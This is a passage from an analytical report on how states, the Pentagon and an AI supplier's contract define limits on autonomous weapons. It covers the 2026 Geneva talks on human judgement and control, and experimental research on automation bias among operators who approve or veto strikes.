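- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

The second exemption covers Phalanx and rests on the argument that waiting for a human can get the crew killed. It is less strict than Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule, which requires human consent before a gun fires at a crewed aircraft. The directive limits the exemption to "materiel" targets, but these probably include a crewed jet, since the jet itself is equipment.

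The third exemption, which the 2012 version lacked, is harder to justify. An uncrewed boat has no crew to save, and the exemption applies even if the attack is not sudden or massed. A navy could therefore skip the senior review for a supervised gun that fires at approaching craft from an uncrewed boat, even though the people most at risk might be aboard those craft.

In cases of urgent military need, any one of these officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. Under the 2012 directive, which Firlej and Taeihagh studied, a waiver could remove every part of that review except the legal review. The 2023 clause does not make this exception. The change matters less than it appears to, because other paragraphs still require a legal review, along with testing, operator training and a design that allows human judgment. But a waiver removes the senior officials' check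 that developers have met these requirements. That check would be most inconvenient in wartime, when developers also have the strongest reasons to cut corners.

Nobody outside the government can tell how well the process works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 congressional research report, which found that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review. DefenseScoop (2023) found that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons they had reviewed or would review. The procedure may have deterred developers from proposing such weapons, or the approvals may be secret. Congress has since legislated on notification of waivers, in a provision summarised in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

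### Britain, China, Russia and Austria

**Britain** used to define autonomy by what a machine can understand. Its 2017 doctrine reserved "autonomous" for systems that can understand higher-level intent and direction, and called systems that follow predefined rules "automated". Phalanx and Harpy are both automated under this definition. The government could therefore promise not to develop fully autonomous weapons without giving up any weapon that existed at the time. The promise may rule out more now that AI models can follow general instructions in plain language.

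Current British policy focuses on the human instead. The Cove, a professional education site for the Australian Army, quotes the phrase "appropriate human oversight" from British military rules of 2024. It also quotes the broader 2022 policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, which promises meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Under this policy, the human may either supervise the weapon in real time or set its operating parameters beforehand.

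Britain's threshold does not correspond to any one level, because real-time supervision is roughly the veto level, while setting parameters beforehand is compatible with level 7 or higher. Under this threshold, a fire-and-forget munition could be acceptable if people chose its area, targets and flight time carefully enough. Article 36 objected in 2013 that people set some parameters of every mission. The objection still applies, although critics can at least argue about what counts as "context-appropriate". In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined.

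**China** divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. In a 2022 working paper, it gave unacceptable weapons five characteristics:

- They are lethal.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can terminate the operation once it has begun.
- They kill indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets.
- They learn from their surroundings and extend their abilities beyond human expectations.

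If a weapon must have all five characteristics in China's definition, which seems the natural reading, the threshold is above level 10. A level 10 computer decides everything and ignores the human, but it does not necessarily kill indiscriminately or teach itself new abilities. International humanitarian law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, so a ban on this category would add almost nothing. China's support in 2018 for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons was therefore a smaller concession than it sounded.

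Weapons that China considers acceptable, by contrast, are always under human control, and people can suspend them at any time. That description fits the veto level or lower. A Harpy that nobody can recall, but that attacks only radars and does not learn, is in neither category, so China could decide later whether to treat it as lawful.

**Russia** defines LAWS as fully autonomous unmanned systems, other than munitions, that carry out combat or support missions without any operator involvement. This most closely matches level 10. Excluding munitions could leave loitering munitions such as Harpy out of the discussion, because the aircraft is itself the warhead. Russia holds that existing law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own form of human control, so it sets no maximum level of automation and would leave lawful whatever IHL already permits.

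The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic said in 2023 that Britain, China, Russia, the United States and several other states had consistently resisted a new binding treaty. That describes Russia well, but China's position is less straightforward because it has supported a ban on a very narrowly defined set of weapons.

In 2018, **Austria**, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding treaty to ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of selecting and engaging targets. Austria has since supported banning weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and regulating the rest. If meaningful control requires a person to decide on every target, the highest level of automation allowed would be the consent level, and Phalanx in automatic mode would be unlawful. If supervision is enough, the limit would be the veto level, and Phalanx would be lawful. A fire-and-forget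 Harpy over a city would be unlawful on either reading. Austria's proposal is much stricter than China's, but states could still argue about whether "meaningful" control permits the defences that navies rely on most.

### Thresholds in a supplier's contract

A company that sells AI models to a military can set its own limits on their use in the contract. The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic kept prohibitions on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans" in its terms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion.

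In January 2026, Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use". He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until the 27th to agree. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

In a public statement that day, Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as ones that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets. He accepted that such weapons might prove necessary for defence, but argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them. His definition puts the threshold between levels 6 and 7, or slightly lower if a hurried veto doesn't count as being in the loop. Claude could still rank targets for an officer or work in a weapon that waits for approval. The terms also applied only to weapons that used Claude, so they didn't cover the Harpy, which finds radars without a language model.

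Even so, Anthropic's limit was stricter than the Pentagon's policy, because the directive doesn't ban any level of automation. OpenAI's own agreement with the department, announced within days, ruled out using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since the directive requires judgment but not a human in the loop, that term would probably permit some weapons that Anthropic's limit excluded.

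The government responded to Anthropic's refusal by designating the company a supply-chain risk to national security. It also ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote in April that the "impetus" for the company's designation was its refusal to authorise the two uses by contract.

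The government's supporters argue that elected officials should decide how the country fights. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* objects to a supplier embedded in military systems "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The objection is serious because voters cannot remove a company's executives, and a limit that takes effect during an operation could lead to deaths. But it applies best to a supplier that interferes after the sale, since a buyer who knows the terms beforehand can choose another product. Amodei's argument was also partly about reliability. A weapon can be lawful to use and still not work well enough, and the company that built the model has relevant knowledge about how well it works.

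The courts have split because the government relied on two separate legal designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The district court called the record behind the government's actions "slim". The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation during the war with Iran, and it upheld that designation two to one on 25 September. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

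These rulings concern the government's power to exclude a supplier, not how much control people must keep over weapons. Trump's June memorandum may matter more for future contracts. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that the memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The Council on Foreign Relations reads this as covering companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. A company can still decline to sell to the Pentagon, but its terms then don't affect the weapons the Pentagon builds with someone else's model.

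## What have states agreed about human control in the Geneva talks?

Only a treaty could set the same limits for many armed forces, because a contract binds one supplier and the Pentagon's directive binds one department. States have discussed a treaty in Geneva for more than a decade. On 4 September 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus a report on what an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems might contain. The states agreed that complying with the law requires "control and human judgement", but they set no maximum level of automation and accepted no new legal obligations. Most parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons then wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty. Russia and the United States did not, and under the consensus rule either could block negotiations.

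### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

The parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings on LAWS, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they asked the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting that the group had met formally for thirty days between 2024 and 2026, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He worked from a "rolling text", a draft he kept revising as states commented.

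The July 2024 draft of the rolling text referred to "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement" (Article 36, 2024). By 2025 the wording had become "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The rolling text did not adopt the campaigners' phrase, "meaningful human control".

Replacing "involvement" with "control" made the demand stronger, because somebody is involved in every launch, even that of a fire-and-forget Harpy. "Context-appropriate" is weaker than "meaningful", though, because it implies that the amount of control will vary without implying a minimum. Britain's 2022 policy already used similar language, and it lets people set a weapon's parameters beforehand instead of supervising it.

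Campaigners did not press hard for the phrase "meaningful human control". In its January 2026 *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Human Rights Watch asked for a ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, or context-appropriate judgment and control, and said that the substance mattered more than the term.

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, In den Bosch asked delegations in 2025 whether IHL always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon starts. Most of the later arguments about wording were really about this question.

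### The measures in the December 2025 draft

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, prohibited the use of LAWS that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, and any use with effects that people cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. Under the text, states "should" ensure human judgment and control over other LAWS through a list of measures.

States should operate lethal autonomous weapons systems under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics. For example, a frigate's captain would have to consider what the ship's gun might hit before switching it to automatic mode. She could make this assessment hours before the gun fires.

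The people responsible should be able to **anticipate and control the weapon's effects**. The draft suggests limiting the types of target, how long the weapon operates, the area it covers, and how many engagements it can carry out by itself. If a commander sent loitering munitions after every radar in a province and the limit were three engagements, somebody would have to authorise the fourth strike. But the draft gives no figures, so a state could set a much higher limit, such as three hundred.

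A system should not be able to make significant changes to its mission parameters without human intervention. This includes changes through machine learning during the mission. For example, a munition sent to find radars should not be able to learn on its own to attack the trucks parked beside them.

Under the draft, people should be able to deactivate the weapon in good time "and/or" the weapon should be able to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A munition that blows itself up after six hours would therefore qualify, even if nobody could call it back before then.

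States should also keep LAWS within a defined perimeter and use them only against military objects, to reduce the risk to civilians. Taken literally, the restriction to "objects" would rule out a sentry gun that fires at people.

### What survived until September

By the last session, held from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the list in the draft no longer included a limit on the number of engagements. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for its return, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Norway conceded that the broader term "scale of operation" covered the number of engagements, but argued that requiring a new authorisation after a set number was a very practical way to keep a weapon within its commander's intentions.

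The restriction to military objects had also been removed. The ICRC (2026) recommended a stricter version for any future treaty, allowing attacks only on military objectives "by nature". This would permit an attack on an enemy radar but not on a truck that soldiers have borrowed.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists further cuts in the adopted report and attributes the weakening to states including Russia and the United States. The final text no longer mentions ethical considerations, the design and development of weapons, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

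| Measure in December 2025 | In the adopted report |
|---|---|
| Responsible chain of command | Probably kept, without the reference to ethics |
| Effects that people can anticipate and control | Probably kept |
| Limits on targets, duration and area | Probably kept, without figures |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Probably dropped |
| No change to mission parameters without a human | Kept |
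| Deactivation or self-destruction | Probably kept |
| Defined perimeter, military objects only | Restriction to military objects probably dropped |

The evidence is strongest for mission parameters, because Turkey cited that measure by its paragraph number hours before the adoption. The evidence for the other measures is indirect. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the report specifies how people exercise control and includes measures for doing so. Human Rights Watch does not list the chain of command, anticipated effects or deactivation among the losses. Neither mentions that the limit on engagements returned.

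The removal of the predictability and explainability requirements may be the most important cut. In August the ICRC (2026) had linked those requirements to the ban on using LAWS whose effects nobody can anticipate, and argued that together they put the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks into practice. The ban may still rule out unpredictable weapons, since a commander can hardly anticipate their effects, but a state that buys a weapon with learned target recognition no longer has to show that anyone can explain why it picks a target. The state can rely on test results instead, which may not reveal what the weapon will do somewhere new.

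### Why the order of the words mattered

During the last session, in den Bosch suggested changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". He also removed "context-appropriate" from the phrase and dealt with context in a separate paragraph.

In the old order, "human" naturally describes both nouns, but in the new order it describes only "judgement". A person still has to judge whether an attack is lawful, but the control might come from something else, such as a geographical limit in the software.

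Israel had objected to the old order for this reason. Its delegate said that treating human judgment and control as a single concept strongly encourages people to read it as ongoing human control over the weapon. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgment when they design the system, set its parameters, plan the mission and decide to activate it, without supervising every stage.

The United Kingdom also supported the change, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that may be necessary to comply with IHL. Humans have to make the judgments that the law requires, and armed forces then put those judgments into effect through control measures, some for people and others for equipment.

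Canada preferred the original wording but was willing to accept the new wording if the text kept its second sentence, so that humans would determine how much control an attack needs. Canada thought people could exercise this control directly or indirectly, before or during the attack.

Singapore thought the chair's edits were moving in the right direction but doubted whether armed forces could apply some of the other proposals. Turkey accepted the final phrase on the understanding that it would not create a legal standard beyond existing IHL or require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, and put this on record shortly before the adoption.

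Pakistan made perhaps the best case for keeping the old word order, with "judgement" before "control". It warned that putting "human" before "judgement" but not before "control" suggests that a machine could control itself, when it is people who draw the boundaries of the area, set the target profile and keep the ability to deactivate the weapon. It also argued that judgement should come first because it determines what the law requires, and control then makes that judgement effective.

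The rest of the paragraph probably mattered more than the order of the nouns. In the chair's suggested version, people exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the expected effects that the use will comply with IHL. Norway read this as suggesting that one decision before activation is always enough. It pointed to the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I, which requires attackers to reassess an attack if circumstances change. Israel objected that the same words might require a human decision about each specific use.

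Pakistan took Norway's point further by distinguishing care from capacity. A commander who studies the area diligently before launching a munition has taken care. But if a bus then stops beside the target and nobody can redirect the munition, the commander lacks the capacity to prevent the harm that the care was meant to avoid. Pakistan feared that a good-faith determination would become a substitute for control.

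States still read the adopted phrase differently. Human Rights Watch summarises the report as affirming that "human control and judgment" are necessary, which puts "human" back in front of "control". Turkey reads the adopted phrase as only restating existing law.

### Air defence and control over effects

Ireland proposed that people should remain able to put their judgment into effect throughout the system's operation. Singapore objected that this seemed to require constant human control, which would contradict the notion of autonomy and be impossible in practice. It gave the example of air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to have the cognitive ability to intervene meaningfully while the system is operating.

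The ICRC took a position soon afterwards that answers much of this objection. It agreed with several states that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon. In its view, the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. The ICRC derives this requirement from existing rules and so does not regard it as a new standard.

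The frigate captain in the earlier example controlled her gun's effects in this sense by clearing friendly aircraft from the sector before switching the gun to automatic mode, so she did not have to react faster than a missile.

Norway defended the Irish idea in a similar way. It did not think the wording required constant control. If the law requires a judgment at a certain moment, people must be able to apply that judgment to the system then. For a gun that is active for ten minutes on the open sea, the important moment may well be activation. A munition that searches a city for six hours will probably face changes that call for a new judgment, so somebody would need a way to stop it, or the commander would have to choose a much smaller area and a shorter time.

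Control over a weapon's effects is a better standard than constant control over the machine, because it applies equally to a catapult, a guided missile and an autonomous gun. But it doesn't settle how much control is enough. The standard refers to a "specific attack", and states have not agreed on how many targets one attack can include. The ICRC pointed out that the measures set no maximum area or duration.

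States also disagreed about whether they have to take the measures. The ICRC considered them a minimum and said all of them applied to every autonomous weapon, even if the details varied. Israel called them practical tools for particular circumstances, and Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. Norway praised the chair's opening line for the list as "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Such wording helps to get a text adopted, but a military lawyer could not use it to determine whether a weapon needs a deactivation switch.

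### Which weapons does the report cover?

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and technological components that operate together. The system is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that kills, without intervention by a human operating it. The international lawyer Aurel Sari quotes and analyses the paragraph in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

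A few hours before the adoption, In den Bosch recorded how the group understood this paragraph, according to a UN transcript. The words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them. A weapon's purpose and primary function are irrelevant, and the group had rejected proposals to define LAWS in those terms. A manufacturer therefore cannot take a gun out of the category by describing it as defensive.

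He also explained the expression "specific group of targets", which helps to separate LAWS from other weapons. It means a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If people choose only a category, and the system determines which objects in it to strike, the weapon is still a LAWS. The Pentagon's directive makes almost the same distinction with its term "specific target groups".

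The table applies the paragraph and the chair's explanation to weapons from earlier sections. Its verdicts are inferences, since the GGE did not publish a list.

| Weapon and use | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Yes | It can engage a crewed aircraft by itself |
| Phalanx in manual mode | Probably | The gun still has the capability |
| A Harpy searches an area for radars | Yes | People chose a category, and the weapon picks the radar |
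| Missiles divide up a line of tanks that a crew has located | Probably not | People determined the group |
| The same missiles search an area where tanks might appear | Yes | People chose only a category |
| A missile flies at an aircraft that the pilot chose | No | A person selected the target |
| A munition that cannot strike without approval | Probably not | Approval is a human intervention |
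| A jammer that cannot kill anyone | No | It cannot cause loss of life |

In both missile rows, the missiles have the same capability, but the group of targets depends on what the crew did before firing. If capability alone determined whether a weapon is a LAWS, the missiles would be LAWS even when a crew fired them at tanks it had already found. The chair's explanation makes sense only if how the weapon is used also counts. A state could then perhaps argue that a gun in manual mode is not a LAWS either.

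Sari also raises a problem about networks. Earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components, which suggested that a part counted only if the weapon needed it to work. In den Bosch maintained that "operating together" means the same thing. Sari doubts this, because a sensor, an analytical program and a launcher may operate together for one strike and separately for the next. Read literally, the phrase might make a sensor or program part of an autonomous weapon simply because it *could* feed information to one. States might then have to review its legality as they would a weapon's. The rules could therefore cover decision-support systems, although Sari finds it unclear whether states intended that.

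The characterisation in the July 2024 draft also covered weapons that need only "nominal human input after activation", which Article 36 welcomed as a way to prevent loopholes. The December 2025 draft leaves this clause out. Without it, a munition whose operator approves every strike by reflex may fall outside the category, and then none of the measures on control would apply to it.

### Rules about use, without a level

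The characterisation roughly matches a line on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A weapon that has to wait for approval is at the consent level and is probably not a LAWS, while one that strikes unless somebody stops it is at the veto level and is a LAWS. The report does not forbid weapons above that line, and the rules it applies to them are the same at level 6 as at level 10.

A weapon at a higher level of automation can therefore comply while one at a lower level does not. Suppose a navy launches a fire-and-forget Harpy for twenty minutes over open sea where the only ship is an enemy frigate, and the munition will destroy itself if it finds nothing. Nobody can stop it after launch, so it is at level 7 or higher. It could still satisfy every measure in the December draft, because an officer has assessed the attack, the area and duration are limited, the target is military, and the weapon cannot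 change its mission.

Suppose a crew leaves a gun in automatic mode beside a busy airport. A sailor watches the display and can cancel an engagement, which puts the gun at the veto level. If the gun can't tell an airliner from an attacker and the sailor has four seconds to notice, the crew can't limit the effects as the law requires. A treaty that banned everything above the veto level would permit the gun and forbid the Harpy, when it seems it should do the opposite.

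Because the GGE's approach regulates the circumstances of use, outsiders would struggle to tell whether a particular mission complied. They would need to know its area, time limit and target profile, and armed forces keep such details secret. A ban on weapons above a certain level of automation would be easy to understand, even if inspectors would struggle to enforce it.

### The Review Conference

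In its report, the GGE asked the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, from 16 to 20 November 2026, to endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Support for negotiations had been growing. In September 2025, 42 states made a joint statement, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). In August 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Human Rights Watch put the number at 76 after the final session, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, or about 55 per cent.

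In October, 50 states called for a strict mandate, with 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. During the conference, the Guardian counted more than 100 states in favour of a new law. Supporting a law is a weaker commitment than accepting a timetable, which may explain why the broader support did not produce one.

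At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia had repeated that it saw no need for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It also said that LAWS have big advantages, including in complying with the law, and that the GGE should remain a forum for discussion. The United States also preferred to let states impose their own controls in line with IHL.

Austria told the same meeting that the September outcome was well below its expectations but gave states a solid basis for negotiating. It warned that another mandate only to discuss would not resolve the outstanding issues.

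Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how states weakened the proposal for negotiations. Russia delayed the conference on its first day by blocking the agenda. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed. On Friday night, supporters of a treaty made repeated concessions, including changing the "protocol" to an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they had been removed by half past three.

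States came away with a two-year mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. The Guardian, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), reported that it "may not carry any legal obligations". Any party can still block a binding text at the end.

Accounts differ on how to divide the blame. The Guardian's report emphasises Russia's objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. Løvold also holds both countries responsible, although in his account of the last night, Russia was the country that refused the word "negotiate". He clearly favours a treaty, and much of his account concerns a meeting behind closed doors.

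Campaigners reacted angrily. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called the result "an empty agreement" that would prolong discussions for years. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, said delay puts civilians at risk because armed forces are already using the technology. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) urges supporters to take the issue elsewhere.

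States could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines, without Russian or American consent. Supporters could then restore the provisions they gave up in September, such as the limit on engagements. But the treaty would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined, and both have just shown little interest in binding rules.

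## Does a person who approves or can veto an attack control it?

A legal instrument on autonomous weapons could require that a person approve every attack, or at least be able to stop it. Either rule protects people only if that person blocks attacks that should not go ahead. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied how well people catch a computer's errors, mostly by testing students and pilots in simulators. They have found that people who work with a fairly reliable computer often miss errors they could have seen, and that telling them to check makes little difference. But people working without a computer also make mistakes, sometimes more than people who have one.

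### Automation bias and loss of situation awareness

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five experiments, describes two kinds of error that result from automation bias, or over-reliance on a computer. In an *omission error*, a person fails to act because the computer raised no alarm, as when a radar operator ignores a contact that the display has not flagged. In a *commission error*, a person follows the computer's instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. The operator in the earlier example who shot down a friendly jet on the display's recommendation made a commission error.

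In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell use *situation awareness* to mean noticing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. An operator who has watched a machine work by itself for hours may lose this awareness, and may then be willing to overrule the computer but no longer know enough to tell when. This is more dangerous at the veto level, because the weapon fires even if the operator is still working out what is happening.

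People can also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, and reject a computer's advice when it is better than their own judgment. An operator who vetoed every engagement would never shoot down a friendly aircraft, but would not stop any missiles either.

### When a reliable aid fails

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did a simulated flight task with a computer aid to people who did it without one. Skitka's NASA report gives more detail on what is evidently the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid sometimes failed, but said that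 the gauges and the map were always right.

The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. For another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students with the aid followed 3.92 of these wrong instructions on average, and 23 per cent followed all six.

The students guessed that the aid announced about 81 per cent of events, but it announced 94 per cent, so overestimating the aid does not explain these errors. An operator can therefore doubt a machine in general and still not check a particular output. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

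The 1999 paper reports that the unaided group did better, but this is true only of the events where the aid failed. Over all 100 events, the aided students responded correctly to about 89 and the unaided students to about 84, so the aid prevented more errors than it caused. For a weapon, however, the kind of error also matters. The aid created opportunities for commission errors that the unaided students never faced, and a commission error with a weapon may mean an attack on the wrong target.

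Skitka then tested some obvious remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some received the usual training, some were told that they *must* verify every instruction from the aid, and some learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half also saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction. A second person, an order to verify or a prompt on the screen made no significant difference to either kind of error. Only the lesson about the errors helped. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 under the usual training, but they missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else.

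This experiment gives little reason to expect that having two people approve each strike, or adding a confirmation box, would make consent much safer. However, its subjects were students pressing buttons for course credit, and the second member of each pair also had to solve multiplication problems.

### Do the levels differ?

In the early 2000s the US Navy was designing a version of its Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested how much a computer should help an operator choose a missile for a target that has just appeared. Sixty-four engineering students each solved one problem with a plain table of missiles and targets, and another with symbols that ranked three possible missiles. For half of the students the ranking was wrong, because they had received intelligence that the algorithm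 could not take into account.

The ranking made students faster, whether or not it was correct. It did not significantly improve their accuracy, and students with a wrong ranking chose correctly less often than those with a correct one. Some of this difference may be because students with the wrong ranking also had an extra piece of intelligence to weigh.

Cummings and Guerlain call the two conditions levels 1 and 2, but a ranked shortlist is closer to level 3. The human still chooses at that level, so automation bias begins below the consent level, where Sharkey used such findings to draw his line. The designers responded by splitting the task in the next prototype. The computer identified the missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead to attack the target, at level 7, and the operator chose among them without a recommendation, at level 1.

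Cummings and Mitchell compared levels 1, 2, 4 and 6. Twelve people, some of them military personnel, each supervised four simulated armed drones. Now and then a text message removed a target from the plan, and the operator had to make sure no drone attacked it. At level 6, the veto level, the operator had up to 30 seconds to cancel before the drones armed and fired by themselves.

The participants destroyed eight wrong targets, seven of them in sessions where the plan changed often. The veto group hit more wrong targets than the groups at levels 2 and 4, even though it scored highest on questions about what was currently happening. Cummings and Mitchell suspect that the veto group's members let the computer fire without checking the targets against the updated plan. But the manual group, who fired every weapon themselves, also hit more wrong targets than those at levels 2 and 4. None of these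 differences was statistically significant, and three people at each level are too few to show which level is safest.

Other comparisons are also inconclusive. Cummings and Mitchell cite two drone experiments by Ruff and colleagues. In the first, operators did better when they had to approve the computer's actions than when they had manual control or a veto, but the second found no difference. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports that pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target and they released the weapon than when the computer did everything. This suggests that making the final decision keeps pilots alert, but it does not show that they make the right decision more often.

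### The lumberjack effect

Small experiments like these are easier to interpret together. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and two others published a meta-analysis of 18 studies, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The meta-analysis tested whether more automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They counted a system as more automated if it worked at a higher level or took over later stages of the task, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information.

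The studies mostly fitted this pattern. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 in routine conditions and −0.34 when people had to take over after a breakdown. Workload and situation awareness both tended to fall as automation increased. The trade-off was sharpest in the few studies comparing systems that only analyse information with systems that also select an action.

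That boundary is lower on the scale than the one between consent and veto, and a computer that selects a target and waits for approval is already above it. A treaty that allowed consent but banned veto would therefore set its limit above the point where this evidence shows the largest change. The evidence fits a veto or consent rule imperfectly, though, because most of the failures were breakdowns that forced people to do the task by hand. An operator who has to reject a wrong target instead faces a computer that appears to be working normally.

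*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) challenged the result with a more realistic experiment, in which licensed crews carried out procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant with different degrees of automation. With more automation, the crews' situation awareness rose and they handled failures no worse. Jamieson and Skraaning had already argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so laboratory results may not carry over.

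Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested how crews handle a failed valve in the plant, not how they handle failed automation. The automated system that helped the crews had kept working, so its benefit was hardly surprising. The experimenters measured situation awareness by asking crews which readings mattered, not what those readings currently were. The crews also reported feeling further out of the loop as automation increased.

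The objection about the valve is convincing, because a person with a veto is there to catch the automation's own errors, and the nuclear experiment included no such errors. But Jamieson and Skraaning are right that most of the 18 studies used students and simple tasks, and Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has settled whether the effect holds for experts at work.

### Are soldiers less prone to it?

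Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023 preprint; study published in 2024). Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from a teammate, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the teammate had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

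People changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that the chance of switching after advice from an AI was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle, and 16 per cent for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

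Switching is not always a mistake, however, because someone who is practically guessing has a good reason to take advice. In the practice rounds, people identified an average of 2.65 of five aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given them 2.5.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers roughly 40 per cent less often than the civilians did. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been tested extensively as when it had not, and whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to them. The civilians barely reacted to the description of the testing.

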